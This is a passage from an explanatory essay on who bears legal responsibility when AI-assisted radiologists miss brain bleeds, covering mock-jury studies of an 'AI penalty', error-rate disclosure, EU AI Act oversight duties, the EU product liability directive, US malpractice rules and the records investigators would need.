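|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and jurors knew its error rate | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and jurors knew its error rate | 48.8% | 73.1% |

More than half of the participants blamed the radiologist even when there was no AI. When the AI had found the bleed, the share rose by almost 17 percentage points. Bernstein calls this increase an "AI penalty" in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. In the cancer case, the rise was 13.5 points.

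The radiologist's defence was not significantly stronger when the AI also missed the bleed than when no AI was used. But each group had only about 130 people, so the 6.3-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, and the experiment could easily have failed to detect a modest benefit.

### Which error rates should jurors hear?

Some participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false, a *false discovery rate* of 50%. Others learned that 1% of the scans it left unflagged contained the abnormality, a *false omission rate* of 1%. In the bleed case, learning these figures reduced blame by 24 and 16 points respectively. In the cancer case, the reductions were 6 and 7 points, which could be due to chance with groups of this size.

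Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know AI makes mistakes. This explanation fits the 50% figure better than the 1% figure, which makes the AI look reliable. Jurors who heard the 1% figure may have reasoned that if such a good system missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see.

The 1% figure does not justify that conclusion, because it depends on how common bleeds are. Suppose the software analyses 10,000 scans and has both of the error rates used in the experiment. If 10% of the scans show a bleed, it finds 918 of the 1,000 bleeds. If only 2% do, it finds 102 of the 200. The same two error rates can therefore describe software that finds 92% of bleeds or about half of them. A jury judging whether the bleed was hard to see would learn more from the software's sensitivity, especially for bleeds of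 that size and type.

At a false discovery rate of 50%, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed. That is a strong reason to look again before a patient receives t-PA, so the rate does not excuse dismissing a flag quickly.

### Does it help to read the scan twice?

The *Nature Health* experiment used the brain bleed case with 282 participants. All of them learned that the AI had flagged the scan but the radiologist had reported no bleeding. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result.

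After a single reading, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) found a breach of duty, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after two readings. The difference is 22 points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33). Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes participants as almost 50% more likely to side against the radiologist after a single reading, but the preprint's counts give 41%.

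The 53% is close to the 56.3% in the no-AI version of the earlier experiment. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but the similarity suggests that reading the scan first may remove the penalty for disagreeing with AI without protecting the radiologist any further.

The two versions differed both in the number of readings and in whether the radiologist had formed an independent opinion. Testing a third version, in which the radiologist read the scan twice after seeing the flag, would show whether jurors valued the extra effort or the independent opinion.

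A hospital could improve its legal position by having radiologists read each scan before and after seeing the AI result, yet still miss nearly as many bleeds. In Pesapane's experiment, wrong AI ratings misled radiologists almost as often when they had decided first.

In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that each practice has to weigh the lower legal risk of adding an unaided reading against the extra time it takes. If that reading added two minutes per scan, 10,000 scans would take about 333 more hours. The legal benefit would come only in the few cases where a radiologist missed something and the patient sued.

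### What the experiments leave out

The participants answered after reading a short description. Real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. If 12 people voted independently at the rates in the earlier experiment, a majority would initially side against the radiologist in 56% of juries when no AI was used and in 92% when the AI had found the bleed. A modest shift in individual opinion could therefore have a large effect on juries, unless discussion cancelled it out.

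The researchers also asked only about the radiologist's duty of care, so the answers don't show what jurors would decide about causation or compensation, or how much blame they would shift to a hospital or manufacturer that was also being sued.

Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether disagreement with AI also counts against doctors in a legal system that relies on experts. They described a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI recommendation about her chemotherapy dose. The analysis included 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians.

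When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups rated rejecting the advice as less reasonable than accepting it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the German physicians' average ratings were 5.31 for rejecting it and 6.03 for accepting it. When the AI had recommended a nonstandard dose, the ratings for rejecting and accepting the advice were statistically equivalent. The American results matched those of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which surveyed 2,000 US adults.

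These results suggest that court-appointed experts might also judge a radiologist more harshly for dismissing a correct AI flag. But the evidence is indirect, because choosing a dose differs from recognising a bleed. The physicians also came from university hospitals and may have had little experience as court experts.

Tacconelli and colleagues say there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. According to Penn State, most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record, and those that reach court take years. AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) states that physicians often bear responsibility in AI-related malpractice cases, but it cites no court ruling. Lawyers can use the mock-jury results when deciding whether to settle, so those results may matter even without a trial.

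### The incentive to agree with the AI

Grayson Baird, who worked on both mock-jury experiments, told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." *Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently in the image archive, so a lawyer could later find a flag that the radiologist had overruled. A radiologist worried about being sued may therefore accept a flag that they believe is false. Baird points out that the patient then goes through the anxiety and discomfort of further tests, and healthcare costs rise for everyone.

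The version of the software that finds 918 of 1,000 bleeds in 10,000 scans also raises 918 false flags. Suppose radiologists correctly dismiss 90% of the false flags and wrongly dismiss 2% of the correct ones. If they accepted every flag instead, they would report 18 more real bleeds and 826 more false alarms, or 45 more false alarms for each extra real bleed.

Whether that is too many depends on what doctors do after a flag. If a colleague can check each disputed scan within minutes, 45 checks may be worth doing to keep t-PA from a patient with a bleed. If doctors withhold t-PA after every flag, patients whose strokes come from clots could lose the chance of treatment. With the same change in the earlier breast screening example, doctors would find about one more cancer among 10,000 women and recall about 447 more healthy women.

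Mock jurors blamed radiologists about as often when the AI had also missed the bleed as when there was no AI. A radiologist who relied on the absence of a flag would therefore face no clear extra penalty, and so has no matching incentive to search unflagged scans more carefully.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of automation bias and override its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case.

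As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by existing safety laws. The law firm CMS lists medical devices among these products. The previous date was 2 August 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

Some products may be exempt from Article 14 even after that date. If a manufacturer sells the first copy of a bleed detector before August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. A private hospital could therefore buy the model in 2029, and neither the hospital nor the manufacturer would have these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Omnibus also allows the European Commission to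 limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws provide equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

Hospitals and manufacturers already have a weaker duty to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### A stronger claim against the manufacturer

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defects, even if they were not negligent. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring their national laws into line. The 1985 directive continues to cover older products.

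A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses and, if it is meant to prevent harm, any failure to prevent that harm. This could help a patient whose bleed the AI missed, though it does not make every miss a defect.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. If the patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

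If a defect and the radiologist's carelessness both contributed to the brain damage, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the radiologist. It also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient. It may be able to recover some of the compensation from the hospital afterwards under national law.

The directive offers much less to a patient whose bleed the AI correctly flagged, because the software may have had no defect. That patient would normally have to bring a negligence claim against the radiologist or hospital under national law. A hospital can also count as a manufacturer if it develops software for its own use, and may in some circumstances if it substantially modifies a product.

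### The American rules

According to AJMC's FAQ article, US malpractice law holds physicians responsible whether or not they used AI, and no federal statute sets a general rule for sharing that responsibility. Hospitals may share liability depending on the facts. Brian Sheppard, a law professor who worked on the mock-jury experiments, told AJMC that software companies typically have little exposure to liability, which leaves individual practitioners in hospitals to bear it.

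FDA rules help only indirectly in deciding who is responsible. Software in the agency's category for sorting urgent scans must not remove cases from the reading queue, and ordinary care remains the default for every case, so a missing flag doesn't excuse the radiologist from reading the scan. The label must describe the intended users and patients, the situations in which the software may fail, and the results of performance tests. In a lawsuit, the patient could use this information to show that the hospital knew about a weakness, and the radiologist could use it to show jurors how often the software is wrong. The FDA regulates the product and its label, but not how many scans a hospital gives a radiologist per hour.

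### Who should answer for an error made in 20 seconds?

Suppose the hospital's schedule leaves the radiologist 20 seconds for each unflagged head scan. The software misses the bleed, and so does the radiologist.

The simplest answer is the clinician who signs off the result. The patient then knows whom to hold responsible, and the radiologist has a reason to check carefully. The Royal College of Radiologists' guidance on contours takes this approach. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful outcome, and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

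Holding the signing radiologist responsible works poorly at 20 seconds per scan if the radiologist cannot slow down, because someone else set the schedule. The legal test allows for circumstances and resources, so a court might excuse the radiologist, but the patient would then need a claim against somebody else. This approach also doesn't settle who is responsible for autonomous reading, where no clinician signs.

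Another approach is to hold responsible *whoever could best have prevented the error*. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, asks whether that is the clinician who accepted a result without enough scrutiny, the developer of an overconfident model or the institution that introduced it without safeguards. In this example it is probably the hospital, because only the hospital could choose to pay for radiologists to spend longer on unflagged scans. The software leaves 8,164 of the 10,000 scans unflagged, including 82 with bleeds. Giving each unflagged scan two minutes instead of 20 seconds would take about 227 extra hours. If that raised the share of these bleeds that radiologists find from 40% to 70%, they would find about 25 more, or one for roughly every nine extra hours.

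Responsibility would depend on the facts. If the manufacturer knew that its software often missed thin bleeds along the skull and didn't tell hospitals, it would be in the best position to prevent the error. If the radiologist had ample time and ignored a flag, the radiologist would be in that position. This makes the approach fairer than blaming whoever signed the report, but it requires a detailed investigation, and the patient may wait years while each party blames the others.

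*Shared responsibility* could spare the patient that wait. AJMC compares healthcare with aviation, where pilots, systems and manufacturers can all bear part of the fault when automation fails. If the radiologist, hospital and manufacturer were jointly liable, the patient could claim the full amount from any of them, and they would divide the cost among themselves. The EU directive allows this among companies liable for a defective product, but it does not cover a radiologist who was merely careless. Dividing the cost in fixed shares would be quicker, but the radiologist would still have to pay for errors caused by the 20-second schedule.

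A *no-fault scheme* would compensate the patient without deciding who was to blame. It would pay patients soonest and could reduce the pressure on radiologists to accept every flag. But if every hospital paid the same contribution, none would have a financial reason to allow radiologists more than 20 seconds for review. Charging hospitals and manufacturers more when their errors were more frequent would give hospitals that reason. The EU directive permits compensation schemes only as a last resort, for people injured by defective products who cannot obtain payment because nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists.

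When an error is made under a hospital's time limit, the strongest case is for the hospital to pay the patient first, because it chose both the software and the schedule. The hospital should then recover part of the cost from the manufacturer if the software was defective. The radiologist should still be held responsible for carelessness that the schedule doesn't explain.

### What records does an investigation need?

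Investigators can divide responsibility fairly only if they can reconstruct what the software produced and what the radiologist did with it.

| Question | Useful records |
|---|---|
| Did the software flag the bleed? | The original output, score, threshold and software version |
| Did the radiologist see the flag in time? | The times when the flag appeared, the radiologist opened the scan and the radiologist signed the report |
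| Did the AI change the radiologist's mind? | Any reading made before the output appeared |
| Why did the radiologist disagree? | A brief reason written at the time |
| Was there enough time to check? | The time spent on the scan and the number of scans waiting |
| Did anyone know about the weakness? | Local test results, complaints, update notices and staff training |

The hospital also needs to keep the scan exactly as the software received it, and the manufacturer needs to keep old versions of the software, so that investigators can rerun the version used at the time on the same scan. The current version might not reproduce the error if an update has since fixed the problem.

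Investigators could test whether a competent radiologist would have found the bleed by mixing the scan with others and asking radiologists to read them without knowing the outcome. They should allow the same time per scan that the original radiologist had, then repeat the test with more time. A large improvement would suggest that the schedule contributed to the miss. The test would need a fairly large number of radiologists, because if 6 out of 10 found the bleed, the share of all competent radiologists who would find it could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

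Hospitals also need to keep these records long enough to be available if a patient sues. Once the duty applies, the AI Act generally requires hospitals to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Under the product liability directive, a patient has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The overall limit is normally ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months could therefore lose the evidence before the patient knows there is a claim.

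Gitau recommends that clinicians explicitly document their confirmation of an AI result before it enters the medical record, and that software make it easy to disagree. Requiring a written reason only when the radiologist overrules a flag would make disagreeing harder than agreeing, which would take one click. Asking for an equally brief reason in both cases would give investigators better evidence without adding to the pressure to agree.
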